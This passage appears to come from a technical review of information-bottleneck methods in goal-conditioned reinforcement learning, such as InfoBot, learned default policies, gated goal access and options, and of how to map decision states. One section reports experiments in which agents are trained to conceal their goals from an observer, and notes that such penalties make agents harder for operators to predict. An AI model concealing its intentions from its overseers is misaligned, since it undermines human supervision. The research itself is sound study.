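Developers of language models have made related mistakes with KL penalties, which they use to keep a model close to the version it started from. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) split the gradient into one part for the divergence at the current word and another for the divergence at later words, and found that popular implementations leave out the second part. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the divergence fell faster with the full gradient than with the best version that ignored later words.

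*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares subtracting the penalty from the reward, which corresponds to the return term, with adding it to the loss that training minimizes, which corresponds to the direct term. In general, either term alone gives the wrong gradient, but together they give the correct one if the data come from the current policy. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, two of the three faulty combinations led to unstable training or collapse, while the third stayed stable.

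Strouse and colleagues point out that Distral, an earlier method for learning many tasks at once, has no direct term and replaces each exact divergence with the log-ratio log[π(a|s,g)/π₀(a|s)] for the one action the agent took. Shah and colleagues show that, with a fixed default, putting this log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient without a direct term. The log-ratio depends on the action, so crediting the action with it already reduces the current divergence. InfoBot uses the exact divergence, which is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it needs a direct term as well as the divergence in the reward.

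### The network and its settings

Goyal and colleagues trained InfoBot with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network predicts the return. Training makes an action more likely if the return exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short.

The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which the agent sees only the cells in front of it. In MultiRoomNXSY, the agent starts in the first of X connected rooms of size at most Y and has to reach a green square in the last one. It sees an area of three by three cells. In FindObjSY, the agent starts in the central room of nine and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. It sees an area of seven by seven cells. In both tasks, the agent can turn left or right, move forward or open a door, and it receives a reward only at the end of a successful episode.

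| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Parallel copies of the agent | 48 |
| Actor | two fully connected layers of 128 units |
| Critic | three fully connected layers of 128 units |
| Encoder | one fully connected layer |
| Memory | an LSTM, a network that summarizes past observations |
| Prior on Z | unit Gaussian, not learned |
| Samples of Z per step | one |
| Goal input | the goal's position relative to the agent |
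| Optimizer | RMSProp, initial learning rate 0.0007 |
| Penalty weights tried | 0.9, 0.1, 0.09, 0.01, 0.005 |

Goyal and colleagues tried five penalty weights for InfoBot in each environment and reported the one that gave the largest improvement. The comparison agent had the same learning rate but no penalty weight to tune, so it had only one chance to do well. Modhe and colleagues had to train every model, including their version of InfoBot, for about ten times as many steps as Goyal and colleagues did, though their models also seemed to reach higher success rates.

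A single junction where the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0 illustrates the effect of the penalty weight. The goal reaches the decoder through a single number, and the encoder uses the best means and standard deviation for each weight. The second column gives the exact calculation from the previous section, with van Dijk's β set to the reciprocal of the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Correct turns, exact penalty | Correct turns, InfoBot penalty | Goal information in the turn | KL from the prior |
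|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 69% | 0.10 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 98.5% | 0.89 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.99 bits | 1.72 bits |

The two approximations increase the penalty for using information, so the agent uses less of it than it would under the original objective. The effect is small at this junction except at the highest weight. In a long maze it adds up, because the agent incurs the penalty at every decision but gets only one reward. With ten such junctions on the way to a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the total penalty for turning correctly every time would be at least 0.69.

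The choice of goal input affects what counts as goal information. If the input is the goal's position relative to the agent, it changes with every step even when the goal is fixed. The same goal therefore gives different inputs in two rooms that look identical, and the agent can use them to work out its own position as well as where to go. The penalty applies to both uses.

The goal can be any input that the designer wants the agent to use sparingly. In one experiment it was a written instruction, such as to go to the northernmost tree. Atari games and simulated walking robots have no explicit goals, so Goyal and colleagues stored states from which the agent expected high returns and used one of them as the goal. The penalty there limits how much the agent's actions depend on which stored state it drew.

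### Memory in the decoder

The LSTM lets the agent use earlier observations, which it needs when it can see only a few cells. But the LSTM can also carry goal information around the bottleneck. Modhe and colleagues warn that a sequence of past observations can reveal the label an agent is following, so a decoder that sees the sequence doesn't need to get the label from Z. They let the encoder use past observations but gave the decoder only the current one.

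In the T with a pillar on the stem, the penalty without memory removes the agent's habit of passing the pillar on the goal's side. If the decoder remembers which side the agent passed on, it can use that memory to make the correct turn, and Z can be empty at the junction. The agent then needs 1 bit in total whether it passes on the goal's side or always on the left. Only the discount, which makes later penalties slightly smaller, still favours waiting until the junction to use the goal. If the agent keeps the habit, the penalty appears at the pillar and the junction looks like a place where the goal doesn't matter.

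An agent may need to remember things unrelated to its goal, such as which rooms it has already searched. If the decoder has no memory, the encoder can pass this information through Z, but with a unit Gaussian prior the training objective then penalizes the agent for it.

### One training step

The following update combines the method of Goyal and colleagues, with the sign of the modified reward corrected, with a critic that receives the goal, as in the algorithm of Strouse and colleagues. It covers n consecutive steps by one copy of the agent. `stop` marks a value that is held constant when computing the gradient.

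```
# Collect experience
for t = 0 to n-1:
    h[t]      = LSTM(observation[t], h[t-1])      # no goal here
    mu, sigma = encoder(h[t], goal[t])
    z[t]      = mu + sigma * noise                # noise ~ N(0, 1)
    a[t]      ~ decoder(h[t], z[t])
    K[t]      = 0.5 * sum(mu^2 + sigma^2 - 1 - log(sigma^2))
    V[t]      = critic(h[t], goal[t])
    r[t], observation[t+1], goal[t+1] = environment(a[t])

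# Compute the loss, working backwards
R = 0 if the episode has ended, else stop(critic(h[n], goal[n]))
loss = 0
for t = n-1 down to 0:
    R = r[t] - beta * stop(K[t]) + gamma * R      # minus, not plus
    advantage = R - stop(V[t])
    loss += - advantage * log decoder(a[t] | h[t], z[t])   # return term
            + beta * K[t]                                  # direct term
            + c_v * (R - V[t])^2                           # critic
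            - c_e * entropy(decoder(h[t], z[t]))           # exploration

update all weights to reduce the loss
```

At the junction of the T, the penalty first lowers the return credited to the agent, and then the direct term moves the two encodings closer to the prior and so to each other. The reward moves them apart, because the gradient of log decoder(a|h,z) passes through z into the encoder. The gradient can pass through z because z is computed as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise, which is called the reparameterization trick. Training settles where another nat of information would add less than β to the agent's reward.

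The update should use the same noise that the agent used to choose its action. The noise then counts as part of the agent's situation, like the cell it is in, and the single sample of Z gives the correct gradient on average. If the program draws new noise for the update, it adjusts the probability of the action under a different Z from the one the agent used to choose it.

The critic can receive the goal without weakening the bottleneck because its prediction never reaches the decoder. The LSTM's output goes straight to the decoder, so giving the LSTM the goal would weaken the bottleneck.

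### Reward in place of a target

The name "information bottleneck" comes from a method for learning from examples. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) describes the method as finding a code Z of an input X that minimizes β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), where Y is the target to predict, such as the label of a photograph. The code should keep as little information as possible about the photograph and as much as possible about the label. In InfoBot, the goal replaces X, and reward replaces information about Y, since the agent isn't told the correct action. Goyal and colleagues point out that if the objective contained information about the correct action instead of reward, their method would be exactly a bottleneck between the goal and that action.

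Both terms of the original method are amounts of information, so β has no units there. In InfoBot, β converts between information and reward. InfoBot's objective includes the return because an agent's actions determine what it sees next, whereas the examples in a data set stay the same whatever the network does with them.

A penalty can also affect training too early. Until the agent first reaches its goal, every reward is zero, so the penalty is the only signal about how to use the goal. This pushes the encoder towards ignoring the goal, even if it might be useful later.

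Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, stay closer to the original method. They penalize information about the state rather than the goal, and treat the agent's actions as the targets, weighting each by how much better than expected it turned out. They hold the distribution of states and actions fixed when they take the gradient, so their update has a direct term but no penalty in the return. Their agent therefore compresses its observations but has no incentive to avoid states that are hard to compress.

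They also found that the noise in Z harms training in three ways. It can make the agent choose a bad action and end the episode early, and it makes the critic's predictions less steady. In algorithms that reuse experience from a slightly older policy, it also adds variance to the correction for the difference between the two policies. They therefore use the mean of Z for acting and for the critic, and keep the noise for part of the update.

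This remedy is risky for an agent trained to reveal its decision states, because the noise limits the information in Z. If Z has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.01 for one goal and −0.01 for the other, its divergence from the prior is 0.00005 nats, so the penalty is almost zero. A decoder that receives the noisy Z can hardly tell the two goals apart, but one that receives the mean could turn correctly every time. Igl and colleagues note that without any noise in the update, their penalty reduces to one on the size of the means. Such a penalty favours small signals but does not limit how much they can convey about the goal.

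## Other ways to restrict goal information, and how to choose

InfoBot sends the goal through a noisy signal and penalizes the agent for the information the signal carries. Researchers have also placed the restriction on the action probabilities, on the distance from a default policy that a second network learns, on whether the agent reads the goal at all, or on a label that stands in for the goal. The choice affects what the researcher needs for training and sometimes what the resulting profile measures.

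### Penalizing the actions directly

The simplest design leaves out the latent variable. Strouse and colleagues train their agent Alice to maximize

J = E[r] + β I(A;G|S)

When β is negative, this is InfoBot's objective before any approximation, and Alice hides her goal. A positive β instead gives her a bonus for every bit of information her actions reveal about it.

The method computes the default policy π₀ exactly, so it is practical only with few goals. Strouse and colleagues also give every goal the same weight in every cell, even if Alice's reaching that cell makes the goal unlikely. The resulting divergence is an upper bound on goal information, so it is safe to minimize but less safe to maximize. For example, an Alice trained to share her goal would collect a bonus of 1 bit for each move in the left arm of the T, although an observer who sees her there already knows her goal.

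They also tried a second quantity, state information:

I(S;G) = E[log p(s|g)/p(s)]

State information measures how much Alice's position reveals about her goal, and it suits an observer who cannot see her actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints. On the T, it is 0 bits on the stem and at the junction and 1 bit in each arm cell, so a map of it would mark the arm cells but not the junction, where Alice decides. Estimating it requires counting how often Alice visits each state with each goal.

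Strouse and colleagues tested both on the five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner. The correct corner was worth +1 and the other −1. They trained Alice alone, froze her policy, and then trained Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. A sharing Alice moved left or right on her first step, while a hiding Alice went up as long as she could. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. Results for an Alice with no information term fell in between, closer to the sharing case. These figures come from five Alices of each kind, using the best of ten Bobs for each Alice.

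Hiding her goal didn't reduce Alice's reward on that grid, because many shortest routes were equally good. In a second game, hiding it meant taking a longer route, and each additional step reduced the value of her reward by a fifth. Alice and Bob each needed a key to open one of two doors, and Bob's route was shorter, so he would win if he learned the goal early. Alice could fetch the key for her door, which gave the goal away, or a master key for both doors, which was farther away. With β at +0.25 or zero, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β at −0.25, she learned to take it in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time. She didn't learn to take it in the other runs, so the penalty doesn't reliably lead an agent to take a longer route, even when doing so would increase its reward.

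Van Dijk and colleagues noticed in 2010 that an agent which uses goal information sparingly also conceals its goal as a side effect, so the same applies to agents that researchers train to find decision states. The penalty makes the profile easier to read by concentrating goal information in a few states, but it makes the agent's goal harder to infer from its behaviour before it reaches them. Strouse and colleagues suggest the opposite setting for agents that people have to supervise, since an operator can better predict an agent that reveals its intentions. An agent that always reaches its goal reveals it by the end, so the penalty can only delay this.

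### Learning the default policy

With many goals, a second network can learn the default. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, train an agent and a default policy together to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t − α KL(π(·|x_t) ‖ π₀(·|x_t^D)) ) ]

Here x_t is everything the agent has observed so far, x_t^D is the part of it that the default may see, and α is the penalty weight. The method follows Distral, which also learns a shared default from policies for separate tasks. Training repeats three steps:

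1. Run the agent for a few steps and compute the KL divergence from the default at each one.
2. Update the agent to increase its reward minus α times the divergence, counting both present and later divergences.
3. Update the default to reduce the divergence, which amounts to training it to imitate the agent without the hidden input.

Step 3 plays the same role as averaging over goals in the alternating solution. If only the goal is hidden, the best default in each state is the agent's policy averaged over the goals that bring it there, weighted by p(g|s). The network learns this average from the agent's own episodes, so the weights don't have to be calculated. In the left arm of the T, it trains only on agents going left, so the divergence there falls to zero. Until the network reaches the best default, the measured divergence is larger than the goal information.

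The divergence measures different things depending on what the default can see. Suppose the agent passes a pillar on the same side as its goal. If the default sees only the current cell, the divergence is 1 bit at the pillar and 1 bit at the junction. If the default remembers the walk, it can predict the turn from the side the agent took, so the divergence at the junction is zero. In van Dijk's terms, the first default gives the total goal information and the second gives only the new goal information. Like memory in InfoBot's decoder, the second default also does little to discourage the agent from passing the pillar on its goal's side.

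At the other extreme, a default with access to all the agent's information could copy the agent, and the penalty would vanish. A default that gives every action the same probability in every situation turns the penalty into the familiar bonus for randomness. With four possible moves, a move chosen with certainty then has a penalty of 2 bits, so the penalty for walking up the stem of the T would total 10 bits, even though the goal has no effect there.

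Galashov and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies: a ball with 3 degrees of freedom, a four-legged walker with 12 and a humanoid with 28. In most tasks, the best default received only data from the body's own sensors, such as joint angles. The default sped up learning considerably when rewards were rare and the body was complicated, but made little or no difference when rewards were frequent or the body was simple.

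They also plotted the divergence during one episode, in which the four-legged walker had to reach a target that then moved. The divergence was high near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn, and much lower between targets. This resembles a decision-state profile, but it covers a single episode, and the default lacked other information besides the goal. In a task where the walker sees a maze through a camera, a default limited to joint angles would have no information about the walls, so the divergence could be high at every corner, even one where all goals require the same turn. A researcher looking for decision states should therefore hide only the goal from the default.

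For faster learning, however, a default that receives very little information can be enough. On 30 first-person tasks with 648 possible actions, Galashov and colleagues used a default that received no input and learned only how often the agent took each action. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and agents trained with it outperformed those trained with a uniform default. The advantage disappeared when the agents used a smaller, hand-picked set of actions that already favoured moving forward.

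### Deciding whether to look at the goal

Even if InfoBot's signal carries nothing on the stem of the T, its encoder has to read the goal there to produce that signal. This is wasteful if the goal comes from a slow planning program or from a message that another agent has to send. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, add a gate, a network that looks only at the state and gives a probability d(s) of reading the goal:

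- With probability d(s), the agent reads the goal, and Z = f(s,g).
- Otherwise, Z is a random draw from the prior, which says nothing about the goal.

The gate limits goal information whatever the encoder f does. Let b record whether the gate opened. Because b depends only on the state, it reveals nothing about the goal, so

I(Z;G|S=s) ≤ I(Z,b;G|S=s) = d(s) I(Z;G|S=s,b=1) ≤ d(s) H(G|S=s)

With four equally likely goals, the goal has an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent reads it with probability 0.2, at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits can pass.

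Far less than that reaches the action. At a crossroads with one exit for each goal, the agent takes the correct exit whenever it looks and a quarter of the time when it doesn't, so it is correct 40% of the time overall. Its choice of exit contains only 0.08 bits of information about the goal, because an observer cannot tell an informed choice from a lucky one. A gate therefore works well when the agent needs the full goal in a few states and not at all elsewhere, but poorly when the agent should use the goal a little at every step. On the T, an agent that looks at its goal only when it reaches the junction does so on one move in eight.

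The paper defines the access probability d inconsistently. In the main text, d is the probability of reading the goal, as above. In the appendix, d is the weight on the prior, so it is the probability of *not* reading the goal. The penalty formula uses the appendix's definition, even where it appears in the main text. Combining it with the main text's sampling rule therefore penalizes the wrong branch.

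The formula can also give a negative value, which is impossible for a KL divergence. For example, it gives −0.51 nats when d = ½, where the swap makes no difference, and the encoder output has a prior density of 0.1. This happens because the derivation subtracts the two logarithms in the wrong order. The derivation also gives the encoder's single-point output a density of 1, but the density of a point is infinite, and so is its true divergence from a Gaussian prior. A noisy encoder like InfoBot's avoids the infinite divergence. If K is its divergence from the prior, d × K is a finite upper bound on the goal information, and the agent incurs K only on the steps when it looks.

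The gate must also choose one of the two sources of Z, because blending them does not limit the goal information in Z. For example, if Z is 0.2 times the encoder's output plus 0.8 times unit noise, an encoder that outputs +10 for one goal and −10 for the other still lets the decoder identify the goal 99% of the time.

In a navigation task, the gated agent read its goal on 20% of steps, a version that learned the gate by ordinary policy gradients read it on 74%, and InfoBot read it on every step. Goyal and colleagues report that the gated agent sent 3.92 bits on average and InfoBot 4.45. These figures are divergences from the prior and cannot be amounts of goal information. At 20% access, 3.92 bits of goal information would require a goal with nearly 20 bits of entropy, or about 800,000 equally likely goals. The largest maze in the paper has twelve rooms, each at most ten cells across, which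 allows fewer than 60,000 positions of the goal relative to the agent.

The gate can also restrict access to other inputs. In a game where six agents had to coordinate to reach landmarks, each agent used the others' messages 23% of the time and ended slightly nearer its landmark than agents that always used them (an average distance of 4.72 against 4.85).

A gate's access probability in each state also gives a profile, which can be computed without a goal. Access probability is a coarser measure than goal information, because a fork with two exits and a crossroads with four can both have an access probability of 1, although choosing an exit takes 1 bit at the fork and 2 bits at the crossroads.

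### Replacing goals with options

All these designs need someone to supply goals and rewards. Modhe and colleagues use arbitrary labels instead, which they call options. A second network guesses the agent's label Ω from the state S_f in which the episode ends, and the agent learns to maximize

E[ log q(Ω|S_f,S₀) / p(Ω) ] − β Σ_t I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀)

where S₀ is the starting state, p(Ω) is the fixed probability of each label and q is the second network's guess. With four equally likely labels, the first term is 2 bits if the guess is always right and certain, and 0 if the network can do no better than chance. It is a lower bound on I(Ω;S_f|S₀), the agent's *empowerment*, which measures how many different places it can reliably reach. The second term is the usual penalty, with the label in place of the goal.

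The two terms are connected by a lemma:

I(Ω;S_f|S₀) ≤ Σ_t I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀)

The proof has three steps. The final state is part of the agent's path, so it contains no more information about the label than the whole path does. The environment responds to actions in the same way whatever the label, so all the path's information about the label comes from the agent's actions. It is the sum of what each action adds for an observer who has seen the path so far. Each action adds at most I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀), because the earlier steps can make the action easier to predict but don't help once the state and the label are known.

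On the T with two labels, one for each end, the empowerment and the sum are both 1 bit, and the whole sum comes from the junction. If the agent also passes a pillar on its label's side, the sum rises to 2 bits and the empowerment stays at 1. The same argument applies to supplied goals. An agent without memory that reliably reaches any of 1,000 equally likely goals from a fixed start needs at least about 10 bits of goal information per episode, regardless of how the penalty distributes them across steps.

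The lemma also limits β. The first term of the objective is at most the empowerment, which is at most the sum in the penalty, so the objective is at most (1 − β) times that sum. When β is above 1, the agent does best by ignoring its label, which scores 0. Since both terms are amounts of information, this limit is the same in every environment. In practice the limit is lower, because training uses InfoBot's upper bound for the penalty, which exceeds the information the agent uses. Modhe and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and at 0.1 the agent never learned to reach different places for different labels.

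The lemma can fail for an agent with memory. Suppose the agent picks a side at random at one fork and remembers it. At a second fork, which looks the same whichever side it picked, it repeats its choice if the label is A and reverses it if the label is B. Each choice alone is equally likely to be left or right under both labels, so both forks score 0 bits, but the two choices together reveal the label. The encoder in the maze experiments receives earlier observations, so the lemma is not guaranteed to hold there.

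Rewarding only the final state also matters. DIAYN, an earlier method for learning skills from labels, rewards the agent for making its label recognizable in every state. If the pillar were two cells long, an agent that passed it on its label's side would lose 1 bit of reward for the choice and gain 1 bit in each of the two cells. DIAYN therefore encourages the agent to choose a side by its label, a habit that a search for decision states is meant to remove.

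The method of Modhe and colleagues needs no reward, but it needs the agent's true coordinates in the training maze, which the second network uses to guess the label. They point out that the lemma doesn't guarantee useful subgoals. The agent learns in training what to do for each label, so a fork that matters for a real task will be missing from the profile if no label sends the agent down one of its branches.

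### Should the code for the goal depend on the state?

InfoBot's encoder receives both the state and the goal, but many recent methods encode the goal alone. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), for example, looks for a code φ(g) that keeps what the agent needs to act optimally and discards the rest. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) argues for a code that also depends on the state. Codes of the goal alone are a special case of this, and knowing the state allows shorter codes, such as the goal's position relative to the agent.

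In van Dijk's larger maze, the code could shrink from the 9.4 bits that identify the goal to about 1 bit per move. A code that is the same in every state has to keep every distinction between goals that matters anywhere in the maze. Limiting such a code can still reduce the goal information used overall, but it cannot show where the agent uses the goal.

In *DAGR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this point and add a module that adjusts a fixed goal code to the current state. With agents that learn from recordings, the module raised success in a large maze from 28% to 82% for a four-legged walker and from 3% to 62% for a humanoid. On a task with two cubes to move, success fell from 60% to 35%. They suggest that navigation benefits because the best move depends mainly on the offset between agent and goal, while the cube task depends on which cube to move first. But in a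 separate set of runs, success in the large walker maze stayed at 85% when they removed the part of the module that compares state and goal. Most of the gain came from the way the module combines its adjustment with the original code.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, success was 39.6 percentage points higher when the same exact code for maze cells was applied to the agent's own state instead of the goal. With a different learning algorithm, the code raised success from 80.8% to 89.9% when applied to the state and made no clear difference when applied to the goal. The module of Lei and colleagues also gives the agent another route to its state, which may account for part of their gain. These three papers support letting the encoder see the state, but none measures how much goal information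 the agent uses in each state, so they do not show that a better score comes with a more accurate profile.

One other recent idea concerns the strength of the restriction. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compresses states and actions, and loosens the compression during learning. The error in the agent's estimates of future reward is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

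where the abstraction error is the part that the compression causes. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, further practice at the same level of detail gains little, so the method allows more detail. Rosas tested this on small problems stored as tables and did not apply it to goals. The equivalent for goals would be to start with a large penalty weight and reduce it. When rewards are rare, that could make the early problem described for InfoBot worse, because the agent would learn to ignore its goal before it had ever reached one.

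### Making the choice

| Restriction | What it needs | When to prefer it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal (InfoBot) | An encoder and a prior | Many goals, or goals given as text or images | The penalty overstates goal information |
| Direct penalty on actions | One pass through the policy per goal | A few known goals; hiding or sharing a goal | Cost grows with the number of goals |
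| Learned default policy | A second network that cannot see the goal | Many goals, complicated bodies, rare rewards | Hiding anything besides the goal distorts the profile |
| Gate | A network that sees only the state | Reading the goal is slow or expensive | Access probability doesn't show how much the agent uses |
| Options | A way to recognize where the agent ended up | No goals or rewards are available | The labels may miss forks that matter |

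For finding decision states, the direct penalty is the best choice when there are few enough goals to average over, provided that the default weights them by p(g|s). The penalty is then the same quantity that the researcher wants to measure after training. With more goals, the closest approximation is a learned default that takes the current state but not the goal as input. The gate is meant for goals that take substantial resources to access, and the options are meant for settings where no goal is given. Profiles from these two methods need more interpretation.

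The penalty weight should depend on the smallest difference in reward that the agent must not ignore. At the junction of the T, where the difference is about 0.15, an agent under the exact penalty turns correctly 99% of the time only if the weight is about 0.033 or less. The difference shrinks as the goal gets further from the junction, so the weight must shrink too. Researchers who would rather set a limit in bits can raise the weight when the agent uses more than the limit and lower it when the agent uses less.

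## Reading decision states from a trained bottleneck, and checking them

After training an agent with a bottleneck, a researcher maps its decision states by running the agent and recording how far the encoder's output lies from the prior in each state. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that the measurement doesn't change the agent.
2. Run many episodes, each with a goal drawn at random. Modhe and colleagues also start each episode in a random cell, so that the agent covers the whole maze.
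3. At every step, record the cell and the divergence KL(p_enc(·|s,g) ‖ q), which the Gaussian formula gives directly from the encoder's mean and standard deviation.
4. Average the divergences over all visits to each cell. The goals appear in this average as often as they bring the agent there, so it uses the p(g|s) weighting.
5. Divide every cell's average by the largest one, so that the scores run from 0 to 1, and mark the cells above a threshold as decision states.

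For step 3, Modhe and colleagues instead draw one sample of Z and record log[p_enc(z)/q(z)], which has the right average but is noisier. If the encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this log ratio has an average of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 2 nats, so it takes about 400 visits to get the cell's score to within 0.1. The formula gives 2 on every visit.

### What the KL score contains

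The score in step 4 is not goal information. The identity behind InfoBot's penalty splits it into two parts, the second of which involves the average encoding (the encoder's output averaged over goals):

goal information in Z + distance of the average encoding from the prior

*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same split for image classifiers, with a group of class labels replacing the state and the image replacing the goal. *S2WTM* (2025), a paper on finding topics in text, credits the version without a state to Hoffman and Johnson (2016).

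The second part can be large even when the first is zero. Suppose the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for every goal in some cell of the stem. The score is ½(4 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, but Z contains no information about the goal. The junction from the earlier example, with means of +0.89 and −0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.45, scores less than half as much.

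| Cell | Encoder output for the two goals | KL score | Goal information in Z | Distance from prior | Goal information in the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem, ideal | mean 0, s.d. 1 for both | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Stem, shifted | mean 2, s.d. 1 for both | 2.89 bits | 0 bits | 2.89 bits | 0 bits |
| Junction | means ±0.89, s.d. 0.45 | 1.16 bits | 0.91 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.84 bits |

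After step 5, the shifted stem cell scores 1 and the junction scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the map incorrectly marks the stem cell and misses the junction.

Training discourages such a shift, but only weakly, because the shift reduces the agent's reward slightly without benefiting it. At a penalty weight of 0.005, the lowest that Goyal and colleagues tried for InfoBot, a shift of 2 nats lowers reward by 0.01 per visit. The shift is most likely to survive in cells that the agent rarely visits and in new mazes, where the encoder has had no training. It can also help the agent, for example when the encoder uses Z to pass remembered information to a decoder without memory.

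The score is an upper bound on goal information, so a low score shows that little goal information passes through Z in that cell, but a high score doesn't show that much does. The appendix where Modhe and colleagues give the formula for their maps mistakenly calls the score a lower bound, although their main text states the inequality correctly. If the score were a lower bound, every bright cell on their maps would be a proven decision state.

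### Removing the mismatch

One remedy is to estimate the average encoding instead of using the prior. The researcher takes K goals that bring the agent to the state, draws one z_i from the encoder for each, and computes

(1/K) Σᵢ log₂ [ p_enc(z_i|s,g_i) / ((1/K) Σⱼ p_enc(z_i|s,g_j)) ]

For the shifted stem cell, every term in the inner sum is the same, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0. The estimate is too low on average and cannot exceed log₂ K, so telling 1,000 goals apart takes at least 1,000 samples. Leaving goal i out of its own inner sum makes the estimate too high on average. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that the true value therefore lies between the two versions on average. If they are far apart, the researcher needs more goals.

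A second remedy is the learned prior q(z|s), which a researcher can also train afterwards on the frozen encoder's output. A Gaussian q(z|s) can match any shift in the encoding, so the score in the stem cell drops to 0. At the junction, however, the average encoding has two peaks, at +0.89 and −0.89, which a single Gaussian cannot match. The closest one is almost exactly the unit Gaussian, so the score there stays at 1.16 bits, although Z carries only 0.91 bits of goal information. A learned Gaussian prior stops the map from marking cells where the goal plays no part, but it still overstates the information where the goal matters.

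The most direct remedy is to ignore Z and compute I(A;G|S=s) from the action probabilities. The researcher puts each goal through the network in the same state, averages the resulting policies to get the default policy, and then averages the KL divergence of each policy from that default. This calculation uses no prior, so it avoids prior mismatch, and the result is comparable with the exact profiles of van Dijk and colleagues. It also leaves out goal information that reaches Z but doesn't affect the action.

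The calculation needs many samples of Z for each goal. Suppose the encoder outputs the unit Gaussian for both goals at the pillar, and the decoder sends the agent left when z is positive and right when it is negative. The agent then picks a side at random, whatever its goal. With one sample per goal, the two goals appear to lead to different sides half the time, so the estimate at the pillar averages 0.5 bits instead of 0. Averaging the decoder's output over a few hundred samples before comparing goals removes most of this error.

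Sampling too few goals causes the opposite error. At the junction of the T, a perfect agent uses 1 bit of information about the goal. An estimate from two random visits averages 0.5 bits, because half the time both visits have the same goal. Ten visits give an average of 0.92 bits. In cells the agent seldom reaches, its actions therefore look less dependent on the goal than they are, unless the researcher can list every goal and its probability.

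If the agent has a memory or a facing direction, as in MiniGrid, the state includes them. The goal information should be computed for each full network input and then averaged over visits to a cell. Pooling the visits first would count differences in direction or memory as differences caused by the goal.

### Setting the threshold

Goyal et al. and Modhe et al. both use the score as a continuous exploration bonus, so neither sets a threshold for which cells count as decision states. A researcher who wants a list of decision states has to choose a threshold.

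Dividing by the largest score makes this harder because it removes the units. A map whose highest score is 0.001 bits looks as sharp as one whose highest score is 1 bit, and one faulty cell can make all the others look weak. A cut-off in bits of action-level goal information has a definite meaning. For example, at a fork with two exits and two equally likely goals, half a bit corresponds to an agent that takes the correct exit 89% of the time.

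The cut-off also has to be higher than the small amounts of goal information that training fails to remove. At a penalty weight of 0.01, removing the last 0.1 bits from a cell gains the agent about 0.0007 of reward, which is easily lost in training noise. Sorting the cells by score helps in choosing the cut-off. A maze of corridors should show a clear gap between the forks and the other cells, but an open room may not, because goal information rises gradually towards the middle. In the empty five-by-five room, a cut-off of half a bit would leave out the corners (0.33 bits) and mark both the centre (1.33 bits) and the middle of each wall (0.70 bits). In such a case, the scores of all the cells are more informative than a list of the cells above the cut-off.

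Each cell on the list can then be tested by swapping the goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) does this in a T-maze where a signal, purple or green, serves as the goal. In each cell, the researchers query the policy twice, once with the agent's actual observations and once with only the signal flipped, and average the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities over 100 episodes. The test needs no bottleneck, encoder or prior.

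The swap gives values on a different scale from goal information. For an agent that turns correctly nine times in ten, the divergence between the two policies is 2.54 bits, while the goal information is 0.53 bits. As the agent approaches perfection, the divergence grows without limit and the goal information approaches 1 bit. The swap also tests goals that would never bring the agent to the cell, so it can mark the arms of the T, as the p(g) average does.

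### Penalties that are too strong or too weak

If the penalty is too strong, the agent stops using its goal and the profile is zero everywhere, a failure called posterior collapse. For example, Modhe and colleagues found that at a penalty weight of 1, the limit that follows from their lemma, their agent became worse at reaching different places for different labels. In some cases it learned no options at all, and the information fell to 0 in every state.

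A zero profile can also be correct, if the task doesn't require the goal. To distinguish this case from a collapsed encoder, the researcher can compare the agent's reward with that of an agent trained without the penalty. If the reward is much lower and doesn't change when the agent is given random goals, the encoder has collapsed. This check has to use the raw scores, since rescaling a collapsed profile to between 0 and 1 only magnifies the noise.

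Modhe and colleagues found it hard to get reasonable results with the penalty applied from the start, so they trained for about 8,000 episodes without it, then raised its weight steadily over about 8,000 more. Without a small bonus for random actions, the policy became deterministic and learned no options.

If the penalty is too weak, goal information appears in many cells where the agent doesn't need it, so the profile has few zeros. Modhe and colleagues call this information sufficient but not necessary, and give it as the likely reason their method worked less well at weights below 0.01. Training again with a higher weight tests for this. Habits like the one at the pillar should disappear with no loss of reward, while the information at the junction should stay until the penalty exceeds the reward gained by turning correctly. A cell that keeps its score over a range of weights, at the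 same reward, is a much better candidate than one that scores high at only one weight.

### Goal information that travels through memory

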